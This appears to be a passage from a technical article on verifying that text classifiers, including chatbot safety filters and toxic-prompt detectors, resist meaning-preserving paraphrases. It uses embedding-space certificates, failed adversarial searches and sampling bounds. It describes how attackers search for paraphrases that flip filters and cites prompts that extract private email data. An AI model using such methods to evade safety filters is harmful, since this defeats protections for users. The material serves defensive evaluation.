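4. Training teaches a small classifier to give the right class throughout the region.
5. A verifier, a program that may use interval bounds or more exact methods, tries to prove that the classifier does so.

They tested it on two tasks that a chatbot's safety filter might perform. The first was recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, using 3,400 such questions and 3,400 other sentences. The second was recognising medical queries, using 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others. They drew regions only around the class that the filter must catch, because the other class has no common meaning to enclose.

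The altered versions included typing errors, small changes such as a repeated word or a different tense, and whole-sentence rewrites. The rewrites came from the language models Polyjuice, which was built to produce variations of a sentence, and Vicuna, a chatbot instructed to rephrase each sentence five times. For example, "How long will I be contagious?" can become "Will I be contagious for long?"

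The simplest region is a cube, which lets each entry of the embedding move by up to ε in either direction. Casadio and colleagues also used boxes that run from the smallest to the largest value of each entry among the embeddings of the altered sentences. They call these semantic subspaces, because the sentences determine their shape. To make the boxes tighter, they first rotated the embeddings so that the axes follow the directions of greatest variation.

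An invented two-dimensional example shows why the shape might help. Suppose an encoder places the constructed review at (0, 0), the "Well-made" paraphrase at (3, 0) and the "bad" version at (0, 1). This arrangement is plausible because Chiang and Lee found that sentence embeddings depend heavily on shared words. A ball centered on the review needs a radius of at least 3 to include the paraphrase, so it also contains the "bad" version. The smallest box containing the review and the paraphrase is the line segment between them, which excludes the "bad" version.

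But suppose a second paraphrase lies at (1, 2). The box must now run from 0 to 3 in one direction and from 0 to 2 in the other, so it contains the "bad" version. The convex hull, here a triangle, would still exclude it. Casadio and colleagues would prefer hulls, but the computation needed for one grows too fast with the number of dimensions.

### The proof starts after the encoder

The verifier examines only the classifier N that sits on top of the encoder E. It proves a statement about points:

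N(z) = y for every z in the region R

An engineer wants to guarantee that N(E(x′)) = y for every meaning-preserving rewrite x′ of a sentence x. Proving that the classifier N outputs y throughout a region R of embedding space guarantees this only if the encoder E maps every such rewrite into R. Nobody has proved that it does, and a proof would again need a definition of all the rewrites.

If the encoder places a paraphrase outside the certified region R, the certificate does not apply to it, and an attacker can search for such paraphrases. An engineer can check whether a particular sentence falls inside R by computing its embedding, but running the classifier on that embedding already shows how the sentence is classified. The certificate is useful for sentences nobody has seen yet, but nobody knows whether the encoder will place those sentences inside R.

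The proof is feasible because it leaves out the encoder. In their main experiments, Casadio and colleagues used a classifier that takes 30 numbers and has one hidden layer of 128 units, with about 4,200 weights in total. The smallest of their three encoders has 22 million weights and the largest has 2.7 billion. They estimate that the best verifiers can handle tens of millions of weights, while BERT has about 110 million. They therefore propose putting a small verified classifier in front of a large language model as a filter, but this filter still depends on an unverified encoder.

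Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. Most points in a region are not the embedding of any sentence, and there is no way to run the encoder backwards to list the sentences inside it. The term also covers an encoder's mistakes, such as putting sentences with different meanings close together. A verified region can therefore contain almost no real sentences, or include sentences that should have another label.

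### Small regions and large regions

To measure how many sentences a region captures, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 altered versions of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries. The table shows the results of using ERAN, a fairly fast verifier, on a classifier without robust training. The boxes come from word-level changes for the robot questions and from Polyjuice rewrites for the medical queries.

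| Regions | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

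The smallest cubes are easy to verify because the classifier's margin cannot change much within them. Suppose the margin changes by at most 1 for each unit of movement in any of the 30 entries. It can then fall by at most 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 within a cube of ε = 0.005, and by at most 1.5 within a cube of ε = 0.05. A sentence with a margin of 1 therefore gets a certificate for the small cube, but not for the large one if the margin does fall by the full 1.5.

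The small cubes contain almost no other sentences. Only 10 of the 11,209 altered medical queries fell inside them, so a verified share of 97.86% is weak evidence of robustness to rewording. Making a cube ten times as wide multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, so it can contain many more sentences but also many more points where the output might change.

A large box around every sentence of one class can also contain sentences of the other class, so a program trims it until it contains none of the known ones. Casadio and colleagues point out that the trimmed box may still contain altered versions of the excluded sentences. If the classifier labels those correctly, no verifier can certify the box.

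Shaping the boxes around altered sentences improves this trade-off. For the robot questions, the boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes but contained 47.67% of the altered sentences, compared with 38.47% for the cubes. For the medical queries, the boxes contained hardly more of the altered sentences than the cubes did, but the verifier certified ten times as many boxes as cubes, even though the boxes had on average about 200 times the volume. This is the best evidence for the researchers' claim that regions built from paraphrases narrow the embedding gap.

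The coverage figures in the table count sentences inside any region, whether or not the region was verified. Nearly half of the altered robot questions were inside a box, but ERAN certified fewer than one box in fifty. The test sentences also came from the same originals as the boxes. Those for the robot questions contained only typing errors and word-level changes, with no whole-sentence paraphrases.

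### Better training and better verifiers

Marabou, a slower verifier that can in principle decide every case exactly, certified many of the boxes that ERAN could not. It raised the verified share from 1.80% to 11.69% for the robot questions and from 50.09% to 61.57% for the medical queries.

Casadio and colleagues then used adversarial training, which uses gradient steps to search each box for the point with the highest loss. This raised Marabou's results to 45.12% and 82.24%. Simply adding Polyjuice rewrites to the training data lowered the medical figure to 38.22%. Training on a finite set of points evidently doesn't make the output constant between them.

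They conclude that building knowledge of the sentences into the boxes was the key to successful training. Their figures only partly support this. On the same robot-question boxes, training on plain cubes of ε = 0.05 gave 41.93%, close to the 45.12% from training on the boxes. On the medical boxes, cube training reached 66.22% with Marabou, well below the 82.24% from box training, but with ERAN it did slightly better than box training.

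With the same classifier and boxes, the share certified depended heavily on the verifier. On the medical queries, a verifier called CORA certified 29.10% of the boxes and α,β-CROWN certified 88.41%, so some of the boxes that CORA left undecided were safe.

Casadio and colleagues turned their regions into safeNLP, a set of test problems for an annual competition between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many safeNLP problems that verifiers solved within seconds, some with a proof and others with a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problems were still in use and that α,β-CROWN took part again and won overall. For classifiers this small, it is now harder to choose regions that contain the right sentences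 than to verify those regions.

### Coverage of paraphrases

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues used stronger rewrites that combined Vicuna's paraphrases with typing errors and word-level changes. They drew new boxes and trained new classifiers. They also tried a similarity filter, which discards an altered sentence if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is 0.6 or less. The results below are for Marabou and the smallest encoder, a version of Sentence-BERT. The coverage figures here seem to count only sentences inside verified boxes.

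| Training and boxes | Robot questions: boxes verified | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical queries: boxes verified | Medical queries: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Adversarial training | 15.92% | 19.00% | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Adversarial training, filtered boxes | 21.89% | 21.65% | 73.47% | 70.60% |

Casadio and colleagues regard the 70.60% as a sign that verified filters could generalise well to medical queries. But the coverage test appears to use the same altered sentences used to draw the boxes. Every sentence used to draw a box is inside it by construction, so coverage should roughly equal the share of boxes verified, and it does in nearly every cell of the table.

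The filtered medical result fits this explanation too. The filter kept 96.2% of the altered medical queries. If those are inside their boxes and the verifier certifies 73.47% of the boxes, coverage should be about 70.7%, which is close to the reported 70.60%. So the reported figure does not estimate coverage of new paraphrases. A fair test would draw the boxes from one set of paraphrases and measure coverage on another, preferably by a different writer.

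The verified share also depends on the encoder. With the largest encoder, a GPT model with 2.7 billion weights, adversarial training achieved only 11.63% for robot questions and 24.92% for medical queries. The GPT model's boxes were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume than Sentence-BERT's, so a better general-purpose encoder is not necessarily easier to certify.

Robust training also made the filter less selective. With Sentence-BERT, the share of robot questions it caught rose from 91.29% to 98.63%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With the largest encoder, only 60.18% of the alarms were correct after training. Half the sentences in this collection are robot questions, so flagging every sentence would be right about half the time.

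### Sentences with the wrong meaning

A region can also contain sentences that need a different label. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one such sentence. They tested for such sentences using 40,270 altered versions of sentences that were not robot questions and 12,709 altered versions of questions that were not medical.

The highest error rate was 0.09%, or three regions out of 3,400, and no medical region contained a wrong sentence. One of the wrong sentences was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?" The denominator includes regions the verifier did not certify, but the rate would still be below 0.5% if only verified regions were counted.

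However, the test detects only sentences inside the boxes that originally belonged to the other class. It misses paraphrases that no longer fit their original label, and those are inside the boxes from the start. For instance, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If it helps to shape a box, a certificate for the box guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a robot question.

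Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 altered sentences. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's paraphrases in the robot-question data no longer had the right label, and the other put the share at 24%. If each box contained four paraphrases and each had an independent 20% chance of losing its label, 59% of the boxes would contain at least one wrong sentence. The true share is probably lower, because errors will cluster among the sentences that are harder to paraphrase. The annotators also agreed poorly on which sentences had changed, so the 20% is uncertain. But an error rate near 20% is hard to reconcile with wrong sentences affecting only 0.09% of regions.

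The medical paraphrases did better. The annotators marked 4% and 0% of them as wrong, though one was unsure about 26%. Paraphrasing a question is less likely to change whether it concerns medicine than whether it calls for a chatbot to identify itself.

The similarity filter can't reliably remove the bad paraphrases, because it uses the encoder whose mistakes are in question. For the robot questions, it kept over 99% of the word-level changes, which included added negations, but only 88% of the typing errors and 67% of Vicuna's paraphrases. It discards rewrites that the encoder places far away, whether or not they keep the meaning. The remaining boxes are smaller and easier to verify, partly because they leave out the paraphrases that the encoder handles worst.

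The harm done by a sentence that is wrongly included in a certified region depends on the region's class. If the region is for questions about whether the chatbot is a robot, the chatbot may disclose that it is a machine when nobody asked, which is harmless. Casadio and colleagues warn that a certified region for safe messages would be riskier, since a dangerous message inside it would count as provably safe.

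### Boxes inside larger models

*Beyond Red-Teaming* applies the same approach to toxic-text detectors built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It defines the region by computing the model's last internal representation of each of 10,000 toxic prompts and drawing rotated boxes around these representations, either one box for all of them or one for each cluster. The proof covers only the classifier's final step, which applies an increasing function to a weighted sum.

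For this step, the interval rule for weighted sums gives the exact worst case, because there are no later layers to loosen the bound. If the lowest possible score is above the threshold, the classifier labels every point in the box toxic. The calculation takes one pass through the list, even for the 8-billion-parameter model, because it doesn't use the rest of the network.

No model passed, because every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would call harmless, even when the threshold was lowered to catch every harmful prompt in the evaluation set. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes these points as safety holes, but they may not correspond to any prompt. If all the prompts used to draw a box score above the threshold, so does every weighted average of them, because the score before the final function is linear. A failing point must then be outside their convex hull, in a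 corner of the box that combines extreme values from different prompts. If one of the prompts scores below the threshold, the box fails because the classifier misses a known example.

The boxes also left out many of the toxic prompts they were supposed to cover. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of 100 new ones, and using separate boxes for clusters raised this to at most 28%. Even a successful proof would therefore have left most new toxic prompts without a guarantee. Nobody can turn a failing point back into text, so developers can't use a failed proof to find a prompt to test or add to the training data.

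## What a failed search for flipping paraphrases proves

Nobody can yet certify a classifier against every paraphrase of a text, so engineers usually test it on computer-generated paraphrases. A paraphrase that changes the output reveals a weakness, but if none does, either the classifier is robust or the search was poor.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse this problem for attacks that use two embeddings, such as Can Türetken and Leippold's GPT-4o attack on financial classifiers. One embedding limits how far a paraphrase may move from the original, and the other determines the classifier's output.

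### Two embeddings of one paraphrase

The first of these is the reference embedding. The attacker may use any text whose reference embedding is within a distance η of the original's. Reference embeddings all have length one, so this sets a minimum cosine similarity. For example, η = 0.2 means a similarity of at least 0.98. The classifier uses the target embedding e(x) and picks a class by the sign of w·e(x) + b, where the weight vector w has length one.

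Texts are separate items, so calculus doesn't apply to them directly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore describe small rewordings by a list u of q numbers that can vary continuously, one for each direction in which the wording can change. Let J_P be the table of slopes that gives the change in the reference embedding for each small change in u, and let J_M be the same table for the target embedding. The squared distances that the two embeddings move are then approximately

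reference: uᵀBu, where B = J_PᵀJ_P

target: uᵀAu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M

The attacker wants a large movement in the target embedding for a small movement in the reference. The highest possible ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu is λ*, the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, which is the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. Within the budget, the target embedding can move by at most η√λ*.

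A large movement doesn't necessarily change the output, because only movement along w changes the classifier's score. The sensitivity in that direction is

Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

and the score can change by at most η√Σ. Let γ be the margin, here the distance from e(x) to the boundary between the classes. In this linear model, a flip is possible exactly when η√Σ > γ. The adjusted margin Z = γ/√Σ is therefore the smallest budget at which the attacker can succeed.

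As an invented example, suppose there are two directions of rewording and the margin is 0.8. J_M and A are both the identity matrix, and B is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.04. One unit of rewording in either direction moves the target embedding by 1. It moves the reference embedding by 1 in the first direction but only by √0.04 = 0.2 in the second. A budget of 0.2 therefore allows 0.2 units of rewording in the first direction or a full unit in the second.

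| Weights w | Σ | Largest change in score | Adjusted margin | Flip possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), reads the first coordinate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| (0, 1), reads the second coordinate | 25 | 1.0 | 0.16 | Yes |
| (0.8, 0.6), reads both | 9.64 | 0.62 | 0.26 | No |

Here λ* is 25, so the target embedding can move by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. This general test rules out flips for every choice of w if that distance is no more than the margin. The margin is only 0.8, so the test certifies none of the three classifiers, although two of them are safe.

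The calculation cannot show whether the flip in the second row is an error. The second kind of rewording hardly moves the reference embedding, so it may be harmless, but it could also be a change from "good" to "bad", which often barely changes a sentence embedding. A large λ* shows only that the two models give different sizes for the same change. Only human readers can decide which model is closer to the meaning.

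### Success and failure are not symmetrical

A successful search produces a text that an engineer can read, checking that its human label matches the original's, and run through the classifier again. One such text disproves the claim that no permitted paraphrase changes the output, without any of the theory above.

A failed search proves only that the paraphrases it tried don't change the classifier's output. A program might write 40 paraphrases of "This is a good film that never drags" and find that the classifier labels all of them positive. Those 40 may not include "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish", which the classifier could still label negative.

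We can conclude more from a failed search only if we know that the candidates cover the permitted region densely. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an exact condition. If every point within a reference distance of η − δ from the original has a candidate within δ of it, then the best candidate changes the score by at least (η − 2δ)√Σ. The true maximum is η√Σ. So if δ is a tenth of η, a failed search rules out flips at 80% of the original budget, as far as the linear model is accurate.

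The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with q, the number of directions. Each candidate covers a ball of radius δ, and together these balls must fill a ball of radius η − δ. If δ is a tenth of η, the larger ball is nine times as wide, so filling it takes at least 9^q candidates. That is 81 for two directions, about 3.5 billion for ten, and about 3 × 10³⁰ for 32, the number used in one of the paper's experiments.

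Generating the candidates at random doesn't avoid this. The paper's theorem about how many random candidates are enough assumes that they can land anywhere in the region. A language model can only produce points that correspond to texts, so the theorem doesn't apply to the candidates it generates.

An attacker who knows the classifier's weights, w, has an easier task. The score changes fastest along a single line through the region, and five evenly spaced candidates would cover that line to within a tenth of the budget. But the candidates must be sentences whose embeddings lie close to the line, and such sentences may not exist. The line also depends on w, so the result would apply only to that classifier.

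### The test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their analysis on FinBERT. They drew 200 sentences from the part of Financial PhraseBank on which all annotators agreed, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. They used a small Sentence-BERT model for the reference embeddings. For the main test, which used 185 sentences, they generated paraphrases with Can Türetken and Leippold's attack and kept up to 40 per sentence, with a median of 35.

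| Method | Sentences with a flip |
|---|---|
| Search over 4 paraphrases | 11% |
| Search over 25 paraphrases | 31% |
| Search over all the paraphrases | 39% |
| Prediction of the linear model | 97% |

The share of sentences with a flip was still rising when the paraphrases ran out, so a longer search would probably have found more. If every paraphrase of every sentence had the same chance of causing a flip, 11% with four paraphrases would imply about 52% with 25. The actual share rose more slowly, so some sentences are evidently much easier to flip than others.

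Poor coverage explains part of the gap between 39% and 97%, but the gap does not measure the share of sentences whose flips the search missed. The search hardly tested the most dangerous direction, the one in which the score changes fastest. Along that line, the largest space between neighbouring candidates typically spanned at least 83% of the budget.

But the linear approximation also predicts too many flips. Wherever the search found a flip, the paraphrase was farther from the original than the adjusted margin predicted. A separate check blended words from the vocabulary instead of using whole paraphrases. In that check, the approximation was accurate up to a reference distance of about 0.03. Beyond that, the real change in score levelled off while the predicted change kept growing. The nearest generated paraphrases were about 0.25 away, roughly eight times as far.

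Another reason is that the main test uses one direction for each paraphrase of a sentence and lets the modeled attacker combine them in any proportions, including negative ones. For example, the attacker can add half of one paraphrase's movement and subtract twice another's. Most such combinations probably correspond to no sentence, which is the embedding gap again. The share of sentences that some acceptable paraphrase can flip is unknown. It is at least 39% if the paraphrases found by the search keep the human label, but no human readers checked whether they do.

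The general bounds could not rule out flips at the distances where real paraphrases exist, which start at about 0.25. A bound based on Σ could not rule out a flip on any sentence once the budget reached about 0.2. A bound based on λ* failed in the same way at almost any budget. It greatly overstated the risk of a flip because the squared movement in the worst direction was typically about 30 times the squared movement along FinBERT's own weights.

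The adjusted margin was much better at ranking sentences. In pairs where the search found a flip within the typical paraphrase distance for one sentence but not the other, the sentence with the flip had the lower adjusted margin 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). An engineer could use the margin to decide which texts to test first or send to a human reader. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.58 between the adjusted margin and the distance to the nearest flip, but it gives the number of flipped sentences as 184. That is hard to reconcile with flips on 39% of 185 sentences, which is about 72, so the correlation deserves less weight.

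### No flips on 1,000 inputs

Failed searches on a random sample of texts can limit how often the same search would succeed on other texts, without any assumption about coverage. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 texts independently from the classifier's normal traffic, runs the same search on each, and finds no flips. If the search would succeed on a share p of that traffic, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3%, that is just under 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the search would succeed on less than about 0.3% of texts. In general, the bound after n failures is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the accepted chance of error.

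This bounds only how often the search succeeds, and the bound can be low simply because the search is weak. A program that always returned the original text would never find a flip, and 1,000 failures would correctly prove that its success rate is low. In the more realistic FinBERT case, an engineer who tried only four paraphrases per sentence would find flips on 11% of 185 sentences and could conclude with 95% confidence that the search's success rate is below roughly 15%. That bound is valid for four attempts, but the same generator finds flips on 31% of sentences with 25 attempts.

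Finding no failures also doesn't show whether failures are rare or impossible. *Clopper–Pearson intervals* are the standard way to turn such counts into bounds, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their lower limit is zero when a sample contains no failures. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could be zero or one in 400.

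The calculation requires independent tests. Testing 50 paraphrases of each of 20 reviews gives 1,000 results, but they aren't independent, because paraphrases of the same review tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all 50 always get the same output, there are only 20 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 14%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that this kind of positive dependence can make 2,000 responses far less informative than 2,000 independent trials.

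If an engineer tests 20 classifiers on the same sample and keeps one that showed no flips, that classifier may have passed by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for a language model whose instructions an engineer selects from N candidates. Its method allots each candidate only 1/N of the allowed chance of error and gives no answer if none passes. With 20 classifiers and 1,000 tests without a flip, this correction doubles the bound to 0.6%. For the same reason, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's simplest sampling bound holds only for a classifier fixed in advance, and they derive a looser one for classifiers chosen with the same data.

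### Sampling the rewrites of one text

The guarantee above concerns a random text from the traffic. An engineer who wants to know about a particular text can instead sample paraphrases of it. The samples must come from a fixed generator, such as a language model with fixed instructions and settings, that produces each paraphrase independently of the others. The engineer then bounds π, the probability that a random paraphrase from this generator keeps the classifier's output.

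Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of this kind in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*. They wanted to know whether further training had made a language model worse at a question, however it was phrased, but the same mathematics applies to flips. They first search for a paraphrase that exposes a failure. If they find none, they draw fresh paraphrases that were not used in the search. After t of these without a failure, π is at least δ^(1/t) with confidence 1 − δ.

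| Independent paraphrases without a flip | Share that keeps the output, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | at least 92.8% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |
| 2,995 | at least 99.9% |

The tester can check the bound after every paraphrase and stop at any point without weakening it. With several generators, the lowest of their bounds holds for all of them at the same confidence. The tester doesn't have to split the error allowance among the generators, because the lowest bound can be too high for the worst generator only if that generator's own bound is too high. The split was necessary for the 20 classifiers because an engineer who picks the best of 20 results benefits if any one of the 20 samples is lucky.

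The guarantee weakens when the paraphrases come from a source other than the generator used in the test. Wang and colleagues measure the difference between two sources by the largest gap between the probabilities that the sources give to any set of texts. If this gap is at most r, the bound falls by at most r. Suppose 10% of the paraphrases people write are of a kind the generator never produces, and the sources otherwise match. A guarantee of 95% then becomes 85%. The test doesn't estimate r, so someone has to justify a value by other means.

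Against an attacker, r can be close to one, and the guarantee then falls to zero. The attacker can submit the same carefully chosen sentence every time, while the generator may produce that sentence only once in a billion attempts.

### Choosing the distribution

This kind of guarantee replaces the perturbation set with a probability distribution over rewrites. It doesn't need a rule that describes the permitted texts, so the distribution can include whole-sentence paraphrases. Whoever certifies the classifier still has to choose the distribution and defend that choice.

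Zhao argues that a reliability claim should state how a particular group of users would phrase the same request and how often they would use each phrasing. Users' past edits could supply some of this evidence. Closeness between embeddings doesn't establish that two wordings ask for the same thing or that anyone would use them. The paraphrases must also have the same correct answer as the original. If some don't, as in Casadio and colleagues' robot-question data, a classifier that keeps its output on 99% of paraphrases will sometimes be wrong to do so.

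Zhao also separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they matter. In the FinBERT experiment, a search over all the paraphrases found a flip for 39% of sentences, while four random paraphrases included a flip for only 11%. The average share of a sentence's paraphrases that change the output must therefore be between about 3% and 11%, not 39%. A company worried about journalists' varied wording would care about this average, while one worried about manipulation would care about the 39%.

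In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language for specifying such distributions. A program selects linked items from a graph, inserts them into templates to make independent prompts, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the model's answers. In one test, they concluded with 95% confidence that the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. Others can inspect and rerun a distribution written as a program, but it may still be unrealistic.

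Chaudhary and colleagues argue that proofs that trace a network's internal calculations are impractical for large language models, and that some failures are inevitable because the space of inputs is so large. If some failures are inevitable, a guarantee that no rewrite in a very broad set causes one would be false, whatever the proof method, though a bound on how often failures occur could still be true.

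### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about ten million samples to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million.

They also found that rare failures can have a common cause. They gave three language models maths problems built from templates in which names and numbers varied. For some templates, one value of one variable accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model kept making mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Failures on paraphrases may also share a cause, since FinBERT often fails on sentences that use "fell" to describe a shrinking loss.

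If some kinds of paraphrase are more likely to cause flips, it helps to sample them more often and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of a generator's paraphrases use "fell", 30% of those cause a flip, and no other paraphrases do. The true flip rate is 0.3%, so 1,000 random paraphrases contain about three flips. If half the sample uses "fell" instead, it contains about 150. Weighting each flip by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 still gives an estimate of about 3 in 1,000, but a much more precise one.

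Kim and colleagues' program uses the failures it has already found to learn which values to favour. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. But they left out combinations of models and templates with too few failures to learn from, and a search that has found no flips has none.

Another way to estimate rare failures is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) generate up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing words with neighbours in an embedding. They fit a bell curve to the classifier's confidence in its second choice across these versions, then calculate how often the second choice would win. If the confidence values don't follow a bell curve, the program transforms them first. This method can give a failure rate above zero even when none of the versions fails.

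Levy and colleagues compared their estimates with exact answers on small networks, which did not process text, and found errors of at most 1%. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between 90% and 95%, but it is far too large to separate 99.9% from 99.999%. A few unusual words could also cause failures that a smooth curve fitted to the other versions of the text doesn't predict.

### Average cases and worst cases

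In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) do not assume a bell curve, which makes their guarantees much weaker. They tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, making random changes to the prompts such as typing errors and different layouts. In their study, a certificate means the model answers correctly on at least 90% of the random variations of a prompt.

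One version of the certificate uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only an average and a variance. Because the inequality holds for every distribution, including very unfavourable ones, its requirement is strict. To guarantee a failure rate below 10%, the average margin must be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, whereas 1.3 would be enough for a bell curve. On average across tasks, this version certified between 8% and 32% of prompts for the unmodified models. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality certified between 0% and 12%.

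Many of the remaining prompts were probably robust too. The random changes shifted each model's scores, and when Zhou and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the average shift, the first range rose to between 14% and 64%. But they state that their changes are not adversarial, so even a certified prompt may have variations that fail.

An attacker can look for those variations by drawing more paraphrases. Suppose 59 clean paraphrases have established that at least 95% of a generator's output is safe. The flip rate could still be nearly 5%, which would give an attacker who draws 25 paraphrases from the same generator a 72% chance of finding a flip. Even at a flip rate of one in 1,000, an attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. An average-case guarantee therefore gives some protection against an attacker who uses the same generator and has few attempts, but very little against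 one who has many.

A worst-case certificate also covers the text an attacker would choose. This is true even of randomized smoothing, although it samples only the defender's random changes to the text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing to detect harmful prompts when attackers replace tokens or add a suffix.

These certificates take much more computation than an average-case guarantee. The study used a million random copies for each of 50 prompts in every setting, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each certificate has a 1% chance of error, so the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 50%.
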